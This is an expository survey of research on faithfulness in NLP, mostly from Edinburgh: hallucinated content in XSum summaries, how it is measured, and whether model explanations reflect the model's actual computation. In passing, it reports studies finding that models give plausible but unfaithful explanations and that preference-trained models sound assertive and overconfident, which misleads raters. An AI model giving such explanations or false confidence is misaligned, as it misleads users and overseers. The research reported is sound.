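# Faithfulness of generated summaries and model explanations in University of Edinburgh NLP research

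## Two meanings of faithfulness

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use "faithfulness" for two properties. A summary is faithful when its source document supports everything in it. An explanation of a model's output is faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the output. Members of the University of Edinburgh's NLP group have worked on both since the late 2010s, often with colleagues at Google and the University of Amsterdam.

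The two are easy to run together, because a single language model can now write a summary and then, when a user asks about a detail, write a reason for that detail as well. An invented case keeps them apart. Suppose the source is this short article:

> A ferry ran aground near Oban on Tuesday morning. Lifeboats took off all 48 passengers, while the 12 crew stayed aboard. The ferry has a licence to carry 60 passengers.

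The model's summary is "Lifeboats took 60 people off a ferry aground near Oban." When a user asks where the 60 came from, the model answers that it added the passengers and the crew. Anyone with the article can see that the number is wrong, but it is much harder to find out whether the model really got it by adding them.

### Support from the source document

A summary is faithful to its source when every statement in it either appears in the document or follows from it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, define the failure rather than the success. For these Google researchers a summary is hallucinated if it contains a span, meaning one or more consecutive words, that the input document does not support. Paraphrase does not count as hallucination, and neither does anything a reader can infer from the document. "Everyone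 but the crew left the ferry" would therefore be a faithful summary of the article, although that sentence occurs nowhere in it. "Lifeboats took 60 people off" is not faithful. The figure 60 does occur in the article, but as the limit on the licence, and the crew never left. (Maynez and colleagues call an error that garbles material from the source intrinsic, and one that brings in outside material extrinsic.)

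Faithfulness to the source is different from factuality, which means being true of the world. If a lifeboat went back for the crew that evening, after the reporter had filed, the summary with 60 would be true but still unfaithful, because nothing in the article supports it. If the reporter had miscounted and there were only 47 passengers, a summary with 48 would be faithful but false.

Researchers disagree on whether it is a fault for a summary to add true information that is not in the source document. Maynez and colleagues accept hallucinations that improve a summary, provided the result is factual given the document and background knowledge. They point out that a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game. However, someone who reads the summary instead of the article cannot tell true additions from false ones without consulting another source.

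On either view, readers can judge support from the text alone, without knowing anything about the model. They may disagree about what follows from a sentence, but they have the same three sentences as evidence.

### Reflection of the computation

An explanation is faithful to the computation when it reflects what actually produced the model's prediction. Reading the article and the explanation is not enough to establish this. The model's stated reason fits the article, and 48 and 12 do add up to 60, but the model might equally have copied the 60 from the sentence about the licence. Both routes lead to the same summary, and the model could give the same reason for either.

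To tell whether the model added the numbers or copied the licence figure, an experimenter has to change the input and run the model again. If the crew numbers 15 instead of 12 and the new summary has 63 people in it, the model was probably adding. If the licence is for 90 and the new summary has 90, it was probably copying, and the stated reason was unfaithful. An input with one feature removed or replaced and the rest left unchanged is called a counterfactual input. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) used the same method on mathematics problems, replacing a worked solution in the prompt with the solution to an unrelated problem and checking whether the model's accuracy fell. Such a test gives evidence but not proof, because both the sum and the licence might have led the model to 60, and changing only one of them might then leave the number the same.

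The usual vocabulary comes from outside Edinburgh. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish a faithful explanation, which reflects the model's actual reasoning, from a plausible one, which people find convincing. An explanation can be either one without the other. A separate text generator that has learned from human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but they may have nothing to do with the model they supposedly explain. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation is how the model reached its prediction. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

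They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. They argue that the same is true of any evaluation that relies on human-provided correct answers, because these bring in people's ideas of what the model should do. An explanation can also measurably help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when it is right, and their own decisions would improve, although the highlighting had no connection with how the model decided.

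De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, apply the argument to rationales. A rationale is a part of the input, usually a set of words, offered as the basis of a prediction. People can mark such words by hand. De Cao and colleagues choose not to score explanation methods by how closely they match these marks, because the marks show which words matter for solving the task, not necessarily the words the model relied on most.

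In the ferry case, an annotator looking for the number of people taken off would mark "all 48 passengers". If the model actually copied the licence figure, a method that correctly picked out the licence sentence would score zero against the annotator, while a method that picked out "all 48 passengers" would get full marks despite being wrong about the model. De Cao and colleagues wanted to find deficiencies in models. Those are usually the cases where a model does not behave as a person would, so a score based on agreement with people is most misleading in the cases where the method would be most useful. They first tested their own method, differentiable masking, on a small artificial task for which they could work out the right answer independently.

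There remains the awkward matter of what an explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no standard definition of a model's reasoning process, and they find three working assumptions behind the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
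- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest.

None of these assumptions is safe. A model that computes the sum and a model that copies the licence figure give the same output on the ferry article but different outputs on the next one, so the reliability of the first assumption depends on the range of inputs tested. The third assumption fails if the sum and the licence figure are each enough to produce the 60.

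Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will find an input on which it departs from the model. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. That standard is sensible for an engineer comparing methods, but the judge needs the stronger assurance that one explanation of one decision is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also name this as a goal, but they leave others to work out how to reach it.

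### How the two properties combine

Neither property implies the other. The table lists two possible summaries of the ferry article and, for each, two ways the model could have arrived at its number.

| Number in summary | Model's stated reason | What produced the number | Summary faithful to the source? | Reason faithful to the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | It added passengers and crew | Adding 48 and 12 | No | Yes |
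| 60 | It added passengers and crew | Copying the licence figure | No | No |
| 48 | It used the sentence about the lifeboats | That sentence | Yes | Yes |
| 48 | It used the sentence about the lifeboats | Another report of the accident in its training data | Yes | No |

The first row is less bad than it looks, because an engineer can use a true account of a faulty computation to work out what to repair. The fault in the last row is dangerous because nobody can find it by comparing the summary with the article. It appears only if someone changes the 48 in the article to, say, 37 and the model still writes 48.

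### Concepts from summarisation

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) describes extractive systems as building a summary by selecting a document's most important sentences and joining them together. Such a system could not have produced the sentence about 60 people, though a sentence taken out of context can still mislead. An abstractive system writes new sentences, which allows it to paraphrase and generalise but also to introduce errors. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because abstractive models tended to copy long passages from the source, according to the 2020 survey *Neural Language Generation*, which covers models of that period.

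Most abstractive systems learn from pairs of documents and reference summaries, which are usually the work of people. For a document $D$ and a reference summary with words $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training adjusts the model to raise the log-likelihood

$$\log p(y \mid D) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, D).$$

Each term in the sum is the log-probability that the model gives to the next word of the reference, given the document and the words so far. Maynez and colleagues observe that this objective does not necessarily reward faithfulness. The number of passengers has no more weight than a preposition. And if the writer of the reference added a detail that isn't in the document, training pushes the model to add such details too.

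A trained system cannot compare all possible summaries, because their number grows exponentially with length. Beam search is a common shortcut that keeps a fixed number of partial summaries, say four, tries every possible next word for each, retains the four most probable results and repeats until the summaries end. The document affects this search only through the model's probabilities, so an unsupported summary ranks above a supported one whenever the model assigns it a higher probability.

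ROUGE, long the standard automatic score, measures the overlap between a summary and a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. If the reference is "Lifeboats took 48 people off a ferry aground near Oban," the summary with 60 instead of 48 shares nine of its ten words and seven of its nine word pairs, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.90 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.78. "Rescuers evacuated the passengers of a stranded ferry" is entirely faithful to the article, but its ROUGE-1 is 0.22 because it shares only the words "a" and "ferry" with the reference.

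Natural language inference (NLI) comes closer to this property. It is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. When NLI is used to check a summary, the premise is made up of sentences from the document and the hypothesis is a sentence from the summary. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) finds this arrangement too coarse. The ferry article contradicts the summary with 60 people. It is neutral towards "The ferry was on its way to Mull", which is just as unsupported.

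### Concepts from the study of explanations

Attribution assigns each part of the input or the network a share in producing the output. For the 60 in the summary, an attribution method might give most of the credit to the licence sentence and a little to the other two. One simple version is erasure, which treats a part of the input as irrelevant if removing it doesn't change the prediction. An attribution is a nonverbal explanation, and like any other explanation, it can be plausible but unfaithful.

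A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. Unlike a reason given afterwards, these steps are part of the text from which the model produces the answer. If the model had written "48 passengers and 12 crew make 60" before its summary, those words could have influenced the number, but again only an experiment could show whether they did. In training, a reward model, a second model that scores responses, often stands in for a human judge. Ferreira and colleagues argue that both have access only to the text, so neither can assess whether a chain of thought is faithful to the computation.

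### The Edinburgh researchers

The university's NLP group, EdinburghNLP, has 14 core faculty by its own count. Ivan Titov, who works mainly on model explanations, has held posts at both Edinburgh and Amsterdam since 2017 and full professorships at both since 2024, according to Titov's *Bio*. Wilker Aziz of Amsterdam is a frequent co-author of Titov's. The University of Edinburgh's *Staff* page lists Pasquale Minervini as a lecturer and Bonnie Webber as an emeritus professor. It also still lists Edoardo Ponti as a lecturer, but Imperial College London's *Dr Edoardo Maria Ponti* page now lists him as an associate professor there. Mirella Lapata holds a chair in NLP at Edinburgh and has also published with a Google affiliation, for instance in Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022), *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*. Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a research fellow, has worked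 in Lapata's group since 2018, according to the group's *Research* page on the University of Edinburgh site. Shay Cohen is a reader, a senior rank below professor. He supervises the doctoral student Zheng Zhao with Webber, and Yifu Qiu with Ponti and Anna Korhonen of Cambridge. Shashi Narayan, who co-wrote many of the summarisation papers, was Cohen's postdoctoral researcher from 2014 to 2019 and then went to Google, according to Cohen's page, *Shay Cohen*.

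## Unsupported content in one-sentence news summaries

Much of the early evidence on unfaithful summaries comes from XSum, a collection of BBC news articles that Narayan and colleagues assembled at Edinburgh in 2018. They wanted a task that a system could not do by copying. Existing collections favoured copying so strongly that abstractive systems tested on CNN and Daily Mail articles often struggled to beat a program that returned the first three or four sentences. Narayan and colleagues instead asked for a single sentence answering the question "What is the article about?"

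Many articles on the BBC's website open with a one-sentence introduction, usually by the journalist who wrote the piece, and a label in the page's HTML makes it easy to extract. Narayan and colleagues collected 226,711 archived articles from 2010 to 2017 and used each article's introduction as the reference summary for the rest of the text. They randomly split the pairs into 204,045 for training, 11,332 for validation and 11,334 for testing.

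Articles average 431 words and summaries 23. About 36% of the words in the summaries do not appear in the article, compared with 17% for CNN and the Daily Mail, and 83% of the pairs of adjacent words are new. As intended, copying from the article works badly. Using the article's first sentence as the summary gives a ROUGE-2 score of 1.6, compared with 11.1 for the same method on CNN and 18.4 on the Daily Mail. Even choosing the article sentence that best matches the reference summary gives only 8.8.

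However, new words do not always add new information. One reference summary reports two deaths after "a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal". The article mentions a small recreational plane and a beach south-west of Lisbon. "Light aircraft" is a paraphrase, and a reader who knows where Lisbon is can infer "Portugal". Counting new words cannot distinguish a summary like this from one that adds facts from elsewhere, and XSum turned out to contain a great many summaries with such added facts.

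### Why the references go beyond their articles

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019) point out in *What is this Article about?* that an introduction is the first sentence readers see, often in bold, and that they read it together with the rest of the article. A journalist who has put a date or a full name in the introduction therefore does not need to repeat it below.

One of the articles is about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London. The introduction begins "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election". The text after it starts with "The Richmond Park and North Kingston MP", which works as an opening only because the reader has just seen his name. The rest of the article repeats his name but not the year of the election. When Narayan and colleagues separated the introduction from the article, they removed the article's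 only mention of 2016. The reference summary therefore contained a detail that its source did not support, although the journalist had made no mistake.

Training then rewards a model for producing such details. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 60% of the introductions to stories like this one give a year that is missing from the rest of the article. If the model assigns probability $p$ to writing a year, the expected log-likelihood of that choice is

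$$0.6 \log p + 0.4 \log (1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 0.6$. A model that kept strictly to the article would score worse, and one that gave the year no chance at all would incur an infinite penalty. A search for the most probable summary can then turn 60% into every time, because in each such case writing a year is the likelier choice. The journalists knew which year it was, whereas the model has to guess, but the formula has no term for that difference.

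Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, make this argument more generally. They checked 300 headlines by hand from Gigaword, another news collection, and found that 35% required facts absent from the accompanying text. One headline says Microsoft is releasing an upgrade on Thursday, though the text doesn't mention a day. A model that learns to expect "Thursday" there will also put days into headlines where they are wrong. The loss (the negative log-likelihood, which training tries to reduce) was on average 1.7 times as high for the unsupported headlines as for the supported ones, so a model can lower its loss considerably by getting better at inventing details.

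Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, tracked errors in summaries while training two models on XSum. The models, BART and PEGASUS, had already learned from large amounts of general text. At ten stages of this training, each model summarised 800 articles, and an automatic classifier counted the sentences with errors. Errors on XSum gradually increased because the models learned the supported words in the reference summaries early and the unsupported ones late. The researchers had expected errors to decline.

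Goyal and colleagues give the example of a reference summary about the rugby player Jack Lam, a flanker who had signed a contract with a Championship club until 2018. The article doesn't mention his first name, his position, the club's division or the contract's end date. After the first 5,000 steps of a further training run with BART, they ignored the half of the reference words with the highest loss. This excluded most of the unsupported words about Lam, and across the dataset the error rate fell while the summaries stayed about as abstractive as before. Since they changed only which words the model learned from, the experiment is good evidence that the references cause at least part of the problem, although a classifier, not a person, counted the errors, which weakens that evidence.

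### Classifying the errors

People did the counting for Maynez and colleagues, who included Narayan, by then at Google. They drew 500 articles at random from the XSum test set and collected five summaries of each, one from the journalist and one from each of four systems:

- PtGen, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article.
- TConvS2S, the convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues had designed for XSum, which also uses the article's topics.
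- TranS2S, a transformer that learned from XSum alone.
- BertS2S, a transformer of the same size that started from BERT, a model pretrained on a large body of other text.

Three annotators, who had practised in two pilot studies, read each of the 2,500 pairs. Maynez and colleagues asked them to ignore the quality of the summary, mark every unsupported span and label it intrinsic or extrinsic. In a second round, three annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the system summaries with marked spans were true. The researchers presumed that the journalists' sentences were true, so they left them out of this round.

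The Goldsmith article illustrates what the annotators had to decide. The table includes a fifth system, GPT-Tuned, which Maynez and colleagues ran but left out of the human study because its automatic scores were poor. The table omits BertS2S because its sentence, "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", has no errors.

| Summary by | Span | What the article supports | Type | True? |
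|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | "Nigel" Goldsmith | His name is Zac | Extrinsic | No |
| PtGen | "elected as the new mayor of London" | He won his party's primary | Intrinsic | No |
| TConvS2S | "Former London mayoral candidate" | He has just become the candidate | Intrinsic | No |
| TranS2S | "Former London mayor" Sadiq Khan | Khan is the likely rival, and Boris Johnson is mayor | Intrinsic | No |
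| GPT-Tuned | "Zac Goldwin" | No such person appears | Extrinsic | No |
| GPT-Tuned | "Labour's candidate" | Labour is the rival's party | Intrinsic | No |
| GPT-Tuned and the journalist | "2016" | The article has no year for the election | Extrinsic | Yes |

Maynez and colleagues discuss most of these spans, but the labels for "elected as the new mayor of London" and "Labour's candidate" follow from the paper's definitions.

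Some spans are harder to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. PtGen's summary also called Goldsmith a "UKIP leader". The article mentions UKIP as a party whose supporters he hoped to attract, so the phrase could count as an intrinsic error. But the article mentions no UKIP leader, and the name "Nigel" suggests that the model drew on other stories about Nigel Farage, who led the party at the time. The annotators still agreed fairly well when sorting words into supported, intrinsic and extrinsic. Their Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.67 and 0.73 for this task and about 0.9 for judgments of truth.

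### How often the summaries went wrong

The next table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each source. A summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one of the same words, and as true only if all three judged it true.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
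| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not checked |

Roughly three in four summaries had unsupported content, whoever wrote them. A looser rule would give a higher rate, since 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries went on to the second round, apparently because at least one annotator had marked something. These figures describe systems from 2018 to 2020 and should not be applied to current models. However, in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), annotators still rated human summaries as more faithful than those of GPT-5.4 and four other recent models.

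The journalists' sentences have the highest extrinsic rate in the table, as one would expect if the systems had learned from the references to add material. The intrinsic errors need another explanation, because the systems made them more than twice as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues attribute them to poor understanding of the document as a whole. The few intrinsic cases among the journalists' sentences could be harmless. For instance, a journalist might write "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them.

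Copying words from the source was only a partial remedy. PtGen, which does this, had the lowest extrinsic rate but the highest intrinsic rate, since a copied word can still be attached to the wrong person or event. Pretraining on other text seems to have helped BertS2S, though only 26.9% of its summaries were faithful, the highest share of any model tested. Its unsupported spans averaged 6.1 words, compared with 8.5 for PtGen.

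Maynez and colleagues thought that the problem must extend to datasets with longer summaries, because longer texts make the task harder. In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) found evidence against this. They tested two versions of PEGASUS on news from 2020 to 2022, one trained on XSum's BBC articles and the other on CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose multi-sentence summaries stay close to the source. Unsupported content appeared in 61% of the BBC summaries and 10% of the CNN ones. The two sets of articles differ in other ways too, but the size of the gap suggests that the reference summaries matter much more than length, and that XSum is a bad case rather than a typical one.

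### How many additions were false

Unsupported content can be true, so a second round of annotation checked how often it was. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The figure is about 94% across the four systems together, but just under 90% for BertS2S alone. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 64.1% of BertS2S's summaries, and 6.6% of all its summaries had extrinsic hallucinations that were true.

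The annotators judged whole summaries, and a summary passed only if they found evidence for everything in it, so this figure is not the share of added details that were false. GPT-Tuned's sentence about Goldsmith would have failed because of "Zac Goldwin", even though its "2016" was correct.

Judging the details one by one gives quite a different result. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) checked each of the 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in BART's summaries of 800 XSum articles. BART had added 862 of them from outside the article. About half of these additions (441) were true, and the other 421 were either false or impossible to verify. BART is a stronger model than the four in the earlier study, which probably explains some of the difference, but how much is unclear because nobody has scored both sets of summaries in the same way. Cao and colleagues also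 found the earlier span labels coarse. When a summary missed the point of its article, the annotators had often marked the whole sentence, including names that the article did support.

### Whether true additions are faults

Maynez and colleagues argue that true additions are acceptable because people naturally draw on what they know when they summarise. They add that a summary for a particular audience should reflect an understanding of that audience as well as of the article. Accepting true additions makes little difference for their own systems. The share of BertS2S summaries counted as good rises from 26.9% to 34.7%, and the other three systems gain less.

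It matters more for BART, and Cao and colleagues go further in defending true additions. In one example, an article on asylum seekers refers only to "Mr Juncker", while BART's summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", a title many readers would find helpful. They therefore trained a summariser with a penalty only for false additions. Measured by their own classifier, the share of names and figures that were true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the share that were true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%.

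*FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries for testing hallucination detectors, takes the opposite view, that a summary should be judged only against its source. If a passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is a hallucination, even though it is true. This example is a weaker argument against tolerating true but unsupported content than it looks, because the summary contradicts the passage. Maynez and colleagues would reject it too, since their annotators had to treat any summary that contradicted its document as not factual. The two views differ on cases like Juncker's title, where the article neither supports nor contradicts the added detail.

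The best argument against tolerating unsupported facts that a model remembers from training is that they go out of date. Cheang and colleagues collected BBC and CNN articles from 2020 to 2022, which were later than the text PEGASUS had learned from. They looked for articles about politicians whose positions had changed after 2019. In one BBC article from 2020, an unnamed prime minister speaks in the Commons two days after announcing a lockdown, and the article names Boris Johnson elsewhere. PEGASUS wrote "Prime Minister David Cameron" in its summary. About 40% of its summaries of the later BBC articles contained outdated information. The rate for ordinary news would be lower, because Cheang and colleagues chose articles likely to provoke the error.

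"Prime Minister David Cameron" would have been an accurate addition in 2015. The model probably produced it much as BART produced "Jean-Claude", by drawing on which words appeared together in training. Cao and colleagues found that many of BART's true additions could be traced to XSum's training articles. XSum makes such associations look more reliable than they are, because Narayan and colleagues split the collection at random rather than by date. For a test article about the 2016 election, the training set can include articles written in the same weeks about the same candidates. In actual use, a summariser has to handle articles newer than its training data.

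A journalist can check a title before printing it, so it is reasonable to tolerate additions from a journalist, but this is harder to justify for a model that has no such check. Even the classifier that Cao and colleagues built to tell true additions from false ones recognised only 56% of the false additions in their data.

The dispute also affects how far researchers can trust XSum's references as a standard. In a 2018 study by Narayan and colleagues, people who compared summaries for informativeness and fluency rated the journalists' sentences well above those of every system. Annotators for *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) judged the same kind of sentence to be worse than the best summaries from language models. That study concludes that comparison with XSum's references can no longer measure progress in summarisation. When scores are based on overlap,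 a system gains by including "2016" and loses by keeping to the article.

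## How support by the source is measured

ROUGE compares a generated summary with a reference summary, so flaws in the reference affect the score. Other scores compare the summary with the document itself. Maynez and colleagues could test both kinds because people had already labelled their XSum summaries. They correlated six automatic scores with these labels using Spearman's coefficient, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree completely.

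| Score | Compares the summary with | Correlation with faithful | Correlation with factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Reference | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| ROUGE-2 | Reference | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| ROUGE-L | Reference | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | Article | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Entailment | Article | 0.431 | 0.264 |

BERTScore is similar to ROUGE but also gives credit for words with similar meanings, so "plane" can partly match "aircraft". This made no difference here, presumably because the problem with XSum's references is the facts they add, not their wording. Entailment did much better, although its correlation of 0.43 is only moderate.

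To compute the entailment score, Maynez and colleagues trained a classifier on sentence pairs from an NLI dataset, then gave it each article and summary and used its probability of entailment as the score. When they picked the highest-scoring of the four systems' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S, the best single system, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. They also warn that a system that copies the article's first sentence will always score well.

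### Entailment between sentences

Earlier attempts to use NLI on summaries had mostly failed. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed this to a mismatch in length between the single sentences the classifiers were trained on and the whole documents they were applied to. In their example, a four-sentence document supports the first two sentences of a summary but not the third, yet a classifier given both full texts gave a 0.91 probability of entailment.

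SummaC instead runs the classifier on every pair of a document sentence and a summary sentence. The results form a matrix $E$ with a row for each document sentence and a column for each summary sentence:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
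| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler of its two versions takes the highest number in each column, which is the best support that any one document sentence gives to that summary sentence. Here these are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. It then averages them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij} = \frac{0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04}{3} = 0.67.$$

Without the third sentence the score would be 0.985.

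A maximum depends on a single number, which the classifier may have gotten wrong. The other version, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses the whole column. It counts the entries in each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1, and a small trained layer turns these counts into a score for the sentence. The layer has so few parameters that 10,000 artificial examples were enough to train it.

Laban and colleagues tested these methods on six datasets of human-labelled news summaries. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent summaries a method accepts and the share of inconsistent ones it rejects. Random guessing would score 50%. SummaC-Conv scored 74.4%, the simpler version 72.1%, and a classifier that read the whole document at once 61.3%.

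On the XSum labels from Maynez and colleagues, however, SummaC-Conv scored only 66.4% and the simpler version 58.4%, while a crude check for names in the summary that were missing from the article scored 63.3%. This is less surprising given how many of XSum's errors add material from outside the article. The method is also poorly suited to one-sentence summaries. "Lifeboats took 48 people off a ferry aground near Oban" is a faithful summary of the ferry article, but the article gives the place in one sentence and the rescue in another. Neither sentence alone entails the summary, so it could score low.

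*Trust but Verify*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), describes a method that Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini developed at Edinburgh. For each summary sentence, the method gradually builds a small set of document sentences to serve as the premise. It also splits summary sentences into smaller parts.

### Questions and answers

To compute a question-answering score, one model writes questions about the summary, another answers them twice, once from the summary and once from the document, and the program then compares the answers. For the summary with 60 people, a good question would be "How many people did the lifeboats take off?", because the summary's answer is 60 and the article's is 48. "Where did the ferry run aground?" would not reveal the error, because both texts give the same answer. In some methods, the questions are about the document instead, which tests whether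 the summary has left something out.

The method's correlation in the 2020 study was very low, at 0.044, partly because Maynez and colleagues had only about 1.5 questions per summary, which left many unsupported words untested. The questions could also be irrelevant to the error. One system wrote that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer, "coal", was in the article. Their question-generation model had been trained on human-written text, and it could copy a hallucination from a summary into the question.

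Later versions, such as QuestEval, which asks questions about both texts, did better. QuestEval reached 69.4% on the six collections that Laban and colleagues used, and 62.1% on the XSum labels. It was slow, processing 23 documents a minute compared with 433 for SummaC-Conv. Lamsiyah and colleagues nevertheless regard question answering as the most effective approach available, partly because a wrong answer shows where the error is. The 0.044 therefore reflects one early implementation more than the question-answering approach in general.

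### The share of supported facts

A sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's short biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. For a text $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

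$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it responds to.

A summary can be scored by splitting it into facts and calculating the share that the source supports. For example, "Lifeboats took 60 people off a ferry aground near Oban" might split into four facts: lifeboats took people off a ferry, there were 60 of them, the ferry was aground, and it was near Oban. If the source article supports three of these, the score is 0.75. Min and colleagues state the assumption that all facts count equally, so an unsupported number of people lowers the score as much as an unsupported place. They also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself.

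The score was designed for checking biographies against Wikipedia, but a summary can be checked against its source document instead. Human evaluators found support for 58% of the atomic facts in ChatGPT's biographies and 71% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Facts irrelevant to the request counted against the score. Checking each biography by hand cost $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version, which finds relevant passages in Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each fact is true.

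The automatic version's reported error of below 2% applies to a model's average score, where wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. It is therefore of little use for judging whether a particular summary is safe to use. ChatGPT was the better judge of individual facts, but it tended to accept unsupported ones, so its averages could be further off than those of a weaker judge with more balanced mistakes. The best method also varied with the model under test. One method came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT but was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI.

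FActScore also does not penalize omissions. A biography of Mary I of England could score highly without explaining how she was restored to the line of succession, and a model can raise its score by writing less. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score.

### What people notice

All these methods gained acceptance because their results agreed with human judgements, so the quality of those judgements matters a great deal. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined it directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Hosking was at Edinburgh, Blunsom at the AI company Cohere, and Bartolo at Cohere and University College London.

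The study used 900 responses, some generated by four language models and the rest taken from existing human-written references. The tasks were to summarise news articles, describe products and answer "how to" questions. One group of crowdworkers checked every response for ten kinds of error. These included "factuality" errors, which were false statements, and "inconsistency" errors, which misrepresented something in the request (for a summary, the request includes the article). Another group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

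The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the errors and drops those that contribute little. It kept six kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the score the most, while factuality and inconsistency errors had much lower weights. People apparently either cared less about these errors or did not notice them, but the overall scores are not enough to determine which.

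Another part of the study suggests that noticing false statements was at least part of the problem. As a check on attention, some crowdworkers saw a response to a different request. They rightly marked it as irrelevant but also found more false statements in it, even though the instructions told them to judge truth regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of a response and let it influence their answers to the specific questions.

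Confident wording had a similar effect. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers checked the results, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves. The table gives the percentage of responses with each error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction | False statements: crowd | False statements: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
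|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Be assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The crowd and the researchers ranked the three conditions in opposite orders. The researchers found the most errors in assertive responses and the crowd found the fewest, missing roughly nine in ten of the responses with false statements. The researchers labelled only about 60 responses per condition and do not claim to have been unbiased, but the differences between their labels and the crowd's are large.

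Assertiveness also correlated strongly with the overall score (0.68), which makes such scores a risky training target. Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

The XSum labels are less prone to these problems because annotators had to mark the unsupported words in a single sentence, which left less room to judge by general impression. But Lamsiyah and colleagues report that annotators often disagree about faithfulness, especially when a summary is highly abstractive.

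### Labels for whole summaries

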